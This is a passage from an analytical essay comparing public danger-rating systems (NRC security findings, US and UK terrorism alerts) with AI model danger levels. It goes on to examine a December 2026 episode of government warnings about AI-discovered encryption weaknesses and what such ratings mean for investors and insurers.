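Two years later, the NRC's own staff wanted to go further. Borchardt (2008), in *Options for Security Openness, Transparency, and Reactor Oversight Process Improvements*, recommended publishing the color of each security finding and the general area it concerned, such as access control. The staff would release information only if it revealed no vulnerability, could not help anyone plan an attack, and concerned a problem that the plant had already corrected or compensated for. Borchardt thought the colors met these conditions. The nuclear industry replied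 that the agency was already open enough. The Commission has counted security findings toward each plant's overall rating since July 2012, as an NRC press release announced, but the public still doesn't see each finding's exact color.

UCS argued that revealing a finding's color gives an attacker little if the temporary protections work, because the finding describes a past weakness. If those protections don't work, the plant is relying on attackers not finding out. UCS also argued that secrecy protects badly run plants, because investors follow the safety colors and have sometimes lowered their forecasts for a company when the colors got worse. It also pointed out that the secrecy was inconsistent. When the NRC publicly asked plant operators five questions about inattentive guards, one company published its entire response, while another didn't even publish its cover letter.

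UCS suspected that the Commission's real motive in 2004 was to avoid bad press from the mock attacks it was about to resume at the plants. This is a guess, because the Commission never publicly explained the decision. Its stated reason has some merit, since a yellow finding shows an attacker which of dozens of plants recently had poor security, and a plant with one serious weakness may well have others. But "greater than green" already reveals most of that. Learning whether the finding was white or yellow would add little for an attacker, though it would help a local official decide how hard to press the plant.

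Outsiders may also be able to guess the hidden color from how the NRC treats the plant, because the NRC responds more strongly to more serious findings.

### What a green finding can hide

A plant can do poorly on a security test and still get a green finding, the lowest color. Every three years, the NRC tests each plant with a *force-on-force* inspection, in which a mock attack team tries to reach and simulate destroying enough equipment to damage the reactor or its spent fuel. Of the 33 exercises in 2025, the agency judged 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective, which means that the plant didn't show that it could carry out its protective strategy properly. All eight exercises judged ineffective between 2018 and 2025 resulted in green findings.

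There may be good reasons for this, since a plant can correct a mistake quickly and has several layers of defense. But somebody who saw only the colors would not have known that any plant had failed an exercise. The annual totals are more informative here, and they don't identify the plants.

The totals can mislead too. The NRC reported 64 security findings in 2025, 48% fewer than in 2024. It also did fewer inspections (162, down from 180), partly because of a government shutdown. That explains only a little of the drop, since findings per inspection also fell, from about 0.68 to 0.40. The agency attributes much of the drop to fewer findings in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, and to changes in how it inspects. Since June 2025, for example, it has told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items unless a plant performs badly. Readers can't tell how much of the drop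 is due to better security and how much to less searching. They have the same difficulty when an AI model scores below a threshold after a brief test.

This will probably get harder. The NRC is combining its 11 security inspection procedures into 4, and after 2028 it plans to watch a single exercise run by the plant instead of running its own.

### The American terrorism alerts

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the White House announced a much simpler scale for terrorism. The Homeland Security Advisory System had five colors: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). *Color Bind* (2007), by the political scientists Shapiro and Cohen, is the best account of what went wrong.

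Senior officials on the Homeland Security Council decided when to change the US terrorism alert level, but the presidential directive that created the color-coded system didn't define what made a risk "high" or "severe". An earlier government plan had described the kinds of intelligence that would trigger each of its levels. The new levels also combined the probability of an attack with its likely severity, so orange ("high") could mean either a probable small attack or an improbable huge one.

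The colors also didn't come with a list of things to do. The designers had expected agencies and local governments to spend a year deciding what to do at each level. Almost none did, perhaps because each assumed that others would. In two large national exercises, in 2003 and 2005, officials were still unsure what a red alert required them to do.

The government never used green or blue. From 2002 to mid-2007, it raised the level from yellow to orange eight times, though some of the later alerts covered only one industry or region. None of these alerts ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. The only red alert came in August 2006, after British police disrupted a plot against airliners, and it applied only to flights from the United Kingdom. Airports were still announcing an orange level in November 2010, when *The Current Threat Level* (Carafano and Zuckerman, 2010)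 reported that the government was about to abandon the colors.

Many terrorism alerts gave people very little information. The May 2003 alert listed possible targets including nuclear plants, dams, bridges, subways, banks and gas stations. Its suggestions for businesses included getting caller ID. During one holiday season, the government raised the threat level but told people to keep their travel plans, which made it hard to see what the alert was for.

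Shapiro and Cohen explain with a little probability why broad alerts don't make people act. Suppose an alert covers *N* possible targets, and there will be at most one attack. Then for each target,

P(attack here | alert) = P(attack somewhere | alert) / N.

A hypothetical company would lose $20 million in an attack and could prevent it by spending $10,000 on guards. If an alert means a 20% chance of an attack on one of 10,000 targets, the company's chance of being attacked is 0.002%, and the guards would save it an average of $400. If the same alert covers only 50 targets, the company's chance is 0.4%, and the guards would save it an average of $80,000. The narrower alert makes the guards worth buying, even though the overall chance of an attack is still 20%.

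The government did start issuing narrower alerts, and the one in August 2004 covered only financial firms in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington. But Shapiro and Cohen warn that naming targets can expose the source of the intelligence, and that companies outside the list may relax because they think they are safe, just as the terrorists look for an easier target. They would rather have the government earn enough trust that people act on a general alert.

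That was difficult because officials sometimes broke their own rules. In February 2003, the administration lowered the level to yellow so that it could raise it back to orange, rather than to red, when the invasion of Iraq began the next month. In September 2003, the Department of Homeland Security decided to raise the level only on credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack. But it raised the level for public transport after the London bombings of July 2005, while saying it had no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. A month later it lowered the level because there were no specific threats. Tom Ridge, who had run the system, later recalled that some officials had been "really aggressive about raising it" when he saw no good reason to.

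### Did the alerts change what people did?

The available studies are mostly polls, and none compares people who got an alert with similar people who didn't. Shapiro and Cohen collected these results:

| Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did people know the level? | National poll, March 2003 | 73% named it correctly |
| Did they find the system useful? | Polling in 2003 | 57% did |
| Did they do anything differently? | Polling in 2003 | 9% reported changing their daily routine |
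| Did they trust the motives? | Two polls, August 2004 | 38% of likely voters thought the alerts might be political; 40% of the public thought increases were at least partly political |
| Did officials have enough information? | Survey of state and local organizations for a congressional panel, 2003 | 60% to 80% wanted more detail on the type, place and time of an attack |
| Did alerts help the president? | Weekly approval ratings, adjusted for the economy and other events | Approval rose by about 2.75 points after a major warning |
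| Did the press care about the color? | Stories in five New York newspapers during the August 2006 red alert | 24 stories contained "terror" and "alert"; 6 of these mentioned the color system |

Publicity doesn't seem to have been the problem, because 73% of respondents knew the color but only 9% acted on it. The 9% isn't necessarily a failure, since the government had often told people to carry on as normal, and many of the measures it wanted were for police forces and companies. People may also misreport their own behavior. A better study would have measured behavior directly, for example by counting reports of suspicious packages before and after an alert.

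The approval figures show that warnings were politically useful, but not that anyone issued them for that reason. People may just support a president when they feel threatened. Still, readers have a reason to discount a warning if they know that whoever issued it benefits from it. An AI company can also benefit from reporting a high danger level, since that advertises how capable its model is.

Anecdotal evidence about local officials supports the same conclusion. At the first orange alert, in September 2002, police in Phoenix went onto twelve-hour shifts, and Utah raised its own alert level. Neither repeated these measures for later alerts. New Jersey's leaders had once threatened to close the state's borders during a red alert, yet its security progress report for 2004–05 mentioned the system only once, in passing. Because so many alerts passed without an attack or a publicized arrest,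 officials could not tell a success from a false alarm.

The one benefit Shapiro and Cohen credit to the system is that state and local emergency plans gradually adopted a common vocabulary for warnings and became more careful about them. So a bad scale may still be of some use if it makes people talk about what they would do at each level.

### What replaced the colors

In July 2009, the government ordered a 60-day review. The Homeland Security Advisory System Task Force found indifference to the system at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. Its members agreed that the system needed major reform, but Security Debrief reported that they were split on whether to keep some version of the colors.

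In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced the colors with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which has two kinds of alert, one for an elevated threat and one for an imminent threat. Each alert is supposed to explain the threat and what people can do about it. Under the old system, the level could stay at yellow for years because nobody wanted to be responsible for lowering it, but the new alerts have an expiry date. The Heritage Foundation's *Orange You Glad the Terror Color Code was Abolished?* praised the new system for offering practical measures instead of colors.

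Officials then hardly used it. Grossman (2015), in *The Problem of Warning*, a Stanford thesis, noted that they had issued no alerts since the system began four years earlier. The requirement that alerts be specific may have been part of the reason, because intelligence agencies often have worrying information that they can't explain in public or tie to a place. In December 2015 the department added a more general notice, the bulletin, for trends that didn't justify an alert. Warnings under the first system had been too frequent and too vague, and officials found it hard to make them more specific without ceasing to issue them.

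### Britain's published threat levels

Britain also has a five-level scale, and it has lasted longer. For years the government gave its threat levels only to public agencies and companies that ran critical services, partly to protect its sources and avoid alerting terrorists. It has published the national level since August 2006. The levels are low, moderate, substantial, severe and critical, and each has a plain meaning. "Severe", for example, means an attack is highly likely. Unlike the American colors, the levels describe only how likely an attack is.

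Officials, not ministers, set the UK's terrorism threat levels. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a group of experts from across government, sets the national level, and the security service MI5 sets the level for Northern Ireland-related terrorism in Northern Ireland. According to MI5's *Threat level for Northern Ireland related terrorism in Northern Ireland reduced*, MI5 decides independently of ministers, considering factors such as the terrorists' capability, intent and timescale. Levels have no expiry date, but officials review them regularly, according to the police site ProtectUK.

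Britain does lower its terrorism threat level. In September 2017, it raised the national level to critical after a bomb on a London train, then returned it to severe two days later. A short period at the top level is easier to take seriously, and costs the police less, than years at orange on the American scale.

Keeping the levels independent of politicians answers the suspicion that politicians use them for their own ends, but it doesn't tell people what to do. In *UK national threat level raised to severe* (2026), announced on May 1, the government advised the public to be "alert but not alarmed" and to report anything that didn't feel right, which is sensible advice at any level. The change probably matters more to police forces and to people who run stadiums and stations, who can plan their staffing around it.

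France has avoided this problem by defining each level as a set of security measures. When the level rises, for instance, cities replace litter bins with plastic bags and public buildings add security checks. Anthropic's term ASL-3 similarly now refers to a package of safeguards. Such a level is easy to check, because anyone can see whether the bins have been replaced, but it gives less information about the danger.

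### Rating an ability instead of an event

INES rates events, and terrorism levels rate what a group of people may be about to do. An accident ends and a plot fails or succeeds, so officials can eventually lower the level. But an AI danger level usually rates what a model can do, and a model that can break into well-protected systems will still be able to do so next year. If anyone can download it, nobody can take it back. Other developers will meanwhile build models with the same ability. Better defenses could reduce the harm, but a single national danger level for AI would probably rise and stay up, much as the American terrorism level never fell below yellow.

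Rating each model separately is more informative but leaves out the total danger. Japan's regulator at first rated three reactor meltdowns as separate accidents. Similarly, ten companies could each correctly rate a model as High while nobody rated the combined danger from all ten, or the danger from the one with the weakest safeguards.

A scale for growing abilities also runs out of levels. Chernobyl and Fukushima both got the top rating on the nuclear accident scale, though Chernobyl was worse. OpenAI gave Astra its top cybersecurity rating in September 2026, so a model ten times as dangerous would get the same rating. The company could add levels or publish how far a model exceeds the threshold.

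Shapiro and Cohen's division by *N* also works differently for AI. They assumed one attack, so a company on a long list of targets could reasonably ignore the alert. If a widely available model can find flaws in common software, many attackers can use it against many companies at once, so a longer list of targets doesn't reduce each company's risk much. A general warning about AI hacking may therefore justify more action than a general warning about terrorism did.

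The NRC's security findings are the closest match to AI danger levels because both describe something an adversary could exploit, and attackers, unlike accidents, can respond to a rating. Borchardt's condition that a plant must first have corrected or compensated for a problem works well for a broken fence, but a developer that waited until an ability was no longer dangerous might never publish that ability's danger level.

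An AI model's danger level is easier to check than a terrorism level. When a terrorism alert passes without an attack, nobody can rerun the month to find out whether the alert was right. Outsiders with access to a model could repeat the same test with a different tester and more time, and discover that its level was wrong before anyone got hurt. The developer could then explain why the final rating differs from the provisional one, as INES already expects governments to do.

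## What happened when governments warned of AI-found weaknesses in encryption?

On December 2, 2026, the US government warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption in everyday use. It didn't say which kinds were affected, who had found the weaknesses or how hard they would be to exploit. Although the warning concerned a whole technology rather than a single model, officials faced the same problem as a developer with a dangerous model, because people needed to prepare but the evidence could help an attacker.

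When someone logs in to a bank's website, their browser uses *public-key cryptography* to check that the site is genuine and to agree on a secret key with it. Most of this cryptography is either RSA, which dates from the 1970s and relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, or *elliptic-curve cryptography*, which is newer and uses shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so cryptographers have designed *post-quantum* replacements that should withstand one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian standards, released the first of these in 2024. The main ones rely on the mathematics of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

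### Two results that Anthropic published

Anthropic had already published attacks on cryptography twice that year. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest keys, it cut the expected work needed for an attack from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack.

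Anthropic released the full paper, including code that demonstrated the attack, so anyone who doubted the result could run it. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the details put nobody at risk. Anthropic still told HAWK's designers in June, gave the US government and industry partners advance copies, and released the paper at the same time as a notice on NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

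Anthropic ended its July post by asking how researchers should react if a model found weaknesses in systems people were using. It didn't offer an answer, which it thought would need input from academia, government and industry.

The second case was a little harder. On November 30, Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind standards that organizations were already adopting. But the results were theoretical, and the computer scientist Steve Bellovin wrote in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that they had little immediate practical relevance to anyone without a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe". Anthropic shared the results with the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Anthropic told readers that the results had no practical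 consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in *structured lattices*, the kind that the new standards use.

### The warnings

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and helps protect the US government's own. On December 2, NSA (2026) told the owners and suppliers of national security systems, such as those that hold classified information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. A separate advisory gave technical instructions.

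The NSA also issued a statement for a wider audience with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The three agencies mentioned the same discoveries but were much more reassuring. That night, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the move to the new standards, according to Paoletto (2026) in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. A mathematician who works on cryptography told her that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

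The first outside confirmation came from Britain on December 3. The NSA had briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat (reported in Constantin, 2026). This was close to an attestation, since someone outside the US government and the companies had vouched for the finding. But it was a comment to a newspaper, and Whitehouse's published remarks don't show whether the NCSC had checked the mathematics or only heard about it.

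Late that afternoon, NIST (2026) announced that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organizations to adopt them faster.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had found the weaknesses. Researchers at each company had found them separately while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government.

| Who, and when | What they disclosed | What they withheld |
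|---|---|---|
| NSA, December 2 | AI companies had made discoveries that affect some systems in use; which algorithms to look for and what to use instead | The companies' names, the weak algorithms, and the nature and cost of any attack |
| ONCD, NSA, and CISA, December 2 | Their assessment that there was no "immediate and widespread threat"; that the companies were American and had helped assess the threat | The same details, and the evidence for the assessment |
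| Eight technology companies, December 2 | Their names and their support for a faster move | Which of them had found anything |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 3 | The discovery was new and valid, and concerned algorithms in use | Which algorithms, and how it had checked |
| NIST, December 3 | It had assessed Anthropic's reported research and still trusted its post-quantum standards | Which older algorithms had a problem, and whether it had seen the private findings |
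| Anthropic and OpenAI, December 5 | They had found the weaknesses, which lie in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the post-quantum standards; dates for moving their own systems | The algorithms, their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries |

### "A significant threat", but not an "immediate and widespread" one

On the same day, the NSA referred to "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but the three agencies, including the NSA, wrote that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still thought businesses should adopt the new algorithms quickly.

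The two assessments can both be true because the intended readers have different secrets to protect. An adversary can record encrypted messages today and wait until it is able to read them. Suppose an organization will need *m* years to replace its encryption, its messages must stay secret for *s* years, and an attack will become affordable in *a* years. Its last messages under the old encryption will be exposed too soon if

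m + s > a.

Suppose an attack becomes affordable in ten years and everybody needs three years to switch. Bellovin notes that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. Adding the three years gives at least 78, far more than ten, so the agency already has a serious problem. A customer whose online order is sensitive for two years has nothing to worry about, because three plus two is only five.

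Hardware creates a similar problem. Many devices check a digital signature before they install new software, and the NSA warned that the algorithm used for this check may be hard to change during the device's lifetime. A government that buys such equipment today could be stuck with a weak algorithm for years.

"Not immediate and widespread" rules out only a threat that is both, so there could still be an immediate threat to a few targets or a widespread threat in several years. Whitehouse's "no immediate threat" and the companies' later assurance that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" rule out more. The NSA's "significant threat" is less alarming in context, because it referred to the new discoveries together with the existing concerns about quantum computers.

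Some of the NSA's urgency also predated the advisory. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, points out that the advisory came 30 days before an existing government deadline. From January 1, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the matter a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

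Writing separately for two audiences can cause confusion because everyone can read both documents. A hospital's network manager had to guess whether to follow the urgent one or the calm one. Britain did better by addressing both groups together. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, told organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up and advised most others to take a measured approach.

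### What the advice gave away

In the advisory, the NSA told operators to list the algorithms they use and to check particularly for certain ones, including most elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography code for the Go programming language, published *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* the same day (Valsorda, 2026). He noticed that the algorithms to check for included the most common curves, which have 256 bits, but not two larger curves or RSA. He inferred that the 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

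Valsorda got further clues by comparing the advisory with the NSA's earlier recommendations. The agency had opposed *hybrids*, which combine an old algorithm with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. It now permitted the most widely available hybrid, which he took as a sign that it was in a hurry. He also thought the attack would run on ordinary computers, because the news came from AI companies and the NSA hadn't mentioned progress in building quantum computers.

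None of this is confirmed, and the list is weaker evidence than it looks. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA didn't describe any of the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that none of them are approved for national security systems. The NSA might have written much the same list without discovering any weakness, if it only wanted its users to find unapproved algorithms.

There were other hints that Valsorda may have been right. The security writer Bruce Schneier updated a blog post to say that a reliable source had told him one of the 256-bit curves was broken. He warned that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. They may call an algorithm broken if an attack takes less work than its designers promised, even if the attack is still impractical. Bellovin came to a similar conclusion, but his agreement adds little because he relied on Valsorda's analysis.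 Anthropic and OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the inference. Valsorda's inference seems plausible, but it is still a guess by a well-informed outsider.

If he was right, an expert needed less than a day to work out the main fact that the government had left out. This would be a clear case of protective advice revealing a weak point, and the NSA probably couldn't have avoided it entirely. Dropping the list and telling everyone to adopt the post-quantum standards would not have been enough, because some equipment can't use them yet and its operators needed to know which old algorithms would do in the meantime. Once the NSA had recommended some of the old algorithms, readers were bound to wonder about the rest.

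The leak may not have helped attackers much. Only a few types of public-key cryptography are in wide use, and anyone with the skill to find a new weakness would probably have studied all of them. The official confirmations may have been more useful to a rival. Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was valid, and Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that two teams had found weaknesses separately. A third laboratory can infer that success didn't depend on one team's luck.

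Defenders badly needed Valsorda's interpretation of the advisory. Even he, who does this work professionally, called it hard to interpret. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, also found the NSA's guidelines unclear and sent readers to Valsorda and other unofficial interpreters. An attacker with good cryptographers could understand the advisory without their help, but a small company with one network engineer probably couldn't.

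Defenders also got conflicting advice. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote on X that his company had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal". He told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected, according to the posts collected in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. But the NSA and Valsorda both considered RSA acceptable as a stopgap. Prince knew something that Valsorda didn't, but he may have named both types to avoid revealing which one mattered, or to be cautious. He later told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. In the meantime, engineers who couldn't yet install the new standards had no good way to decide whether to bother switching to RSA.

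### The wrong discovery

For three days, many readers couldn't tell which discovery the government meant. Anthropic had published its lattice papers only two days before the warning, and they were the only recent AI result on cryptography that was widely known. Otto presented the NSA's advisory as following from them. Dille and DiMolfetta (2026) had explained the day before the warning that the papers didn't threaten current systems, but their headline, *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption*, suggested that the new standards were in doubt.

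This confusion could have led people to do the opposite of what the government wanted. The agencies were telling everyone to move to lattice-based standards, but a manager who thought AI had just weakened lattices might sensibly have decided to wait. Even Schneier, in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), was surprised by the advice, because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new.

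Careful readers could find clues, as Matishak and Martin did when they noticed that the NSA had referred to several companies, not one, and that its guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged. Valsorda even found the lattice papers reassuring, because they showed that AI companies were examining the new standards and had found nothing worse.

NIST could have settled the question on December 3, but the confidence it expressed seems to cover only the results Anthropic had published. Readers didn't get an answer until December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and didn't affect the post-quantum standards.

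The first announcement should have included those two facts. Attackers would have learned almost nothing from them, since the government was unlikely to recommend standards it believed were broken. But defenders would have known that the recommended replacement was sound, which was probably the most important thing for them to know after the warning itself.

### Bitcoin and the rush to migrate

Bitcoin owners had reason to worry, because elliptic curves protect most cryptocurrency wallets. Bitcoin was at a two-year low on December 3, according to the headline of Constantin (2026), *Prince*. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, says the December 2 announcement triggered "a dramatic decline".

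The timing supports that explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the fall the warning caused. A price rarely drops to a two-year low in one day unless it was already fairly close. Investors had also heard about Anthropic's lattice papers on November 30 and then about Prince's posts. Some may have sold because they misunderstood the papers, and others because they expected everyone else to sell.

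On December 3, hours after the warning, four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer, more secure types of address. CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, linked the transfers to the warning. The owners haven't explained the transfers, and all four wallets might belong to one person, but moving the coins was a reasonable precaution.

Reuters reported that Google and Mozilla, the community behind the Firefox browser, were also speeding up their moves to stronger encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish theirs in several years but now aimed for the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. By comparison, an executive order in June had given US agencies until 2030 and 2031 to convert their most important systems.

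The two companies' new deadlines may be the most informative thing they published. Outsiders can't examine the evidence, but they can see how much effort the people who have examined it are prepared to make. A company that privately thought the weaknesses were trivial would have little reason to squeeze several years of work into a few months, though it might do some of it for publicity. The deadlines also don't reveal how an attack works. It would help if the companies later reported whether they had met the deadlines.

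### Was it right to say so little?

Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, made the most detailed criticism in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). He objected that NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards, had said very little and hadn't linked to its one statement from its home page or news pages. Academic cryptographers were mostly silent too. As he understood it, those who knew the details had promised secrecy and risked losing access if they spoke. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

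His main worry was that people without solid information would panic and replace their encryption too quickly. A rushed replacement costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. He compared it to the year 2000 computer problem, but without the years of planning and testing. He cited a November outage at the Federal Aviation Administration as a warning about network changes.

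Nobody seems to have reported a failed migration in the first few days after the warning, so this part of the criticism is a prediction. It's a reasonable one, but it applies more to the warning's vagueness than to its urgency. If only some algorithms are weak, an organization that doesn't know which ones has to hurry to replace them all, when it could otherwise replace the weak ones first and take its time over the rest.

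Anthropic and OpenAI defended their approach by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. The second argument supports doing the research, but it doesn't justify withholding the results, because outsiders can't trust a system based on tests they haven't seen.

The first point is a better argument for withholding the method. Software maintainers can sometimes fix a flaw in days, but replacing a type of encryption means changing browsers, servers, certificates and hardware that belong to millions of organizations. If the companies had published their methods on December 2, attackers could have started working on attacks long before most of those organizations had replaced their encryption.

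But delay doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded, because the sender can't re-encrypt the adversary's copy with a better algorithm. Publishing the method in 2028 would still expose a sensitive message from 2026. Staged disclosure therefore works less well for weaknesses in encryption than for most software flaws. The method may have to stay secret until the old messages no longer matter, which for some governments could be decades.

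Anthropic seems to have followed a fairly sensible rule in deciding what to publish. It had earlier published the attack on HAWK, with code, because nobody used HAWK, and the lattice results because nobody could use them against a real system. It withheld the December findings, which concern cryptography that people rely on now. The disadvantage is that readers can again infer danger from what a company leaves out.

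Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, argued that week for careful disclosure, a position between secrecy and full publication. In her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, she also opposed slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

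That argument also implies that secrecy can work only for a limited time. If another laboratory is likely to find the same weaknesses within a year, withholding the method gives defenders about a year. The public needs to know roughly how long defenders have, even if it never sees the method. So far, the companies have given only their own deadline of mid-2027, which isn't necessarily an estimate of when attackers will find the same weaknesses.

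### Restrictions on the research itself

Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser to argue against slowing research, but didn't mention that they had paused some of their own. *The New York Times* had reported on December 3 that both companies paused it at the NSA's request. Geo News added on December 7 that Google had stopped its AI-powered cryptography research in November, and that Anthropic had been waiting since October. The sources were anonymous, and the NSA, Anthropic and Google didn't respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

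These reports also weakened Anthropic and OpenAI's attempt to hide exactly when they made their discoveries. If the NSA was already asking Anthropic to pause in October, it presumably had a reason to worry at least a month before it warned the public. Some companies also heard before the public did, since Cloudflare had been briefed by the time Prince posted. It remains unclear how much of that month defenders could use.

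According to the same sources, the NSA has proposed stricter rules to AI companies. The agency might require security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit how far commercial users can search for weaknesses, and demand to see any significant finding first. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they would be the strictest US limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to control the export of encryption programs and eventually failed.

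OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and thought officials were right to decide who sees what, and when. Soghoian replied that foreign companies would do the research that Americans couldn't, since "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Some foreign cryptographers might even lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

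If the NSA got a first look, it would also decide what to tell the public in future warnings, and it benefits from some weaknesses staying secret because it breaks codes itself. Soghoian raised the possibility that the NSA had already known about these weaknesses, though he has no evidence and acknowledges that only people with access to classified information could say. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it finds, but he considers it tilted toward secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people outside the intelligence agencies to have a say in any decision to keep such a weakness secret.

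## What do investors and insurers do with a published danger level?

Bitcoin's fall after the December encryption warning suggests investors may react to a danger notice even when they can't tell what it refers to. A danger level for an AI model is harder to trade on, because it can be good or bad news for the company that publishes it.

A high level may delay a model's release, as it did with Astra, and delays are expensive for companies with large fixed costs. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, and that some of these agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. A high level may also lead to stricter regulation. If someone later uses the model to cause harm, the victims' lawyers can cite the level as evidence that the developer knew about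 the danger, though the developer can cite its tests and safeguards as evidence that it took care.

On the other hand, customers pay for capable models, and a model that can find unknown flaws in a browser is probably good at ordinary programming too. Companies that sell security products may also gain if the announcement persuades people to spend more on defenses.

Suppose investors expect a model to earn $1 billion a month. A finding that the model is more dangerous than they thought delays its release by three months, which costs the developer $3 billion. But the finding also shows that the model is better than they thought, so they now expect it to earn an extra $300 million a month in its first year, or $3.6 billion in total. The developer's share price should therefore rise slightly.

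Share prices also leave out most of the harm from a catastrophe, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested. If a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but its shareholders' expected loss is at most $1 billion. Human extinction is the extreme case, since nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen. A rising share price is therefore poor evidence that investors think a model is safe.

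### How information can destroy insurance

Suppose ten firms know that exactly one of them will lose 100 next year, but not which one. Each has a 10% chance of having the loss. If each pays an insurer 10, the insurer collects 100, which is just enough to cover the loss, ignoring the insurer's own costs.

Then someone publishes a signal that reveals which firm will lose. The other nine no longer need insurance, and no insurer will cover the tenth for less than 100. The total loss hasn't changed, but one firm now bears all of it and may go bankrupt. Beforehand, all ten firms would have preferred that nobody publish the signal.

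This is the *Hirshleifer effect*. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that when people can only trade what they already have, a risk-averse community would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until trading is over. Firms that bought insurance before the signal are still covered, but if they renew their policies every year, that protection lasts only until the next renewal.

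The conclusion changes when people can act on the information. If the unlucky firm can prevent its loss by spending 30, the signal reduces the total cost from 100 to 30. Each firm's expected cost, calculated before anyone sees the signal, falls from 10 to 3, even though no firm can insure against being the one that has to pay. So the Hirshleifer effect is a reason for caution mainly when a signal identifies a victim who can do little to reduce the loss.

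A less precise signal does some of the same damage. If it raises one firm's chance of loss to 55% and lowers every other firm's to 5%, the fair premiums become 55 and 5. The first firm can still buy insurance, but at more than five times the old price.

### When everyone loses at once

AI danger levels don't usually apply to one particular victim. If a model can break into common software, it may put thousands of companies at risk at the same time, which is a different problem for insurers than a risk to one company.

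Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that all ten firms in the example lose 100 in the same year. Each firm's risk is the same as before, and premiums of 10 still bring in 100, but the claims could reach 1,000. The insurer needs much larger reserves, or it has to limit what it covers. Keeping the danger secret would leave this problem unsolved and stop the insurer from preparing for it.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes warnings in Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public. Anthropic said that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more damage than any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover. This is Anthropic's view of the insurance market. Insurers' own contracts would be better evidence of what they exclude and what they require from customers.

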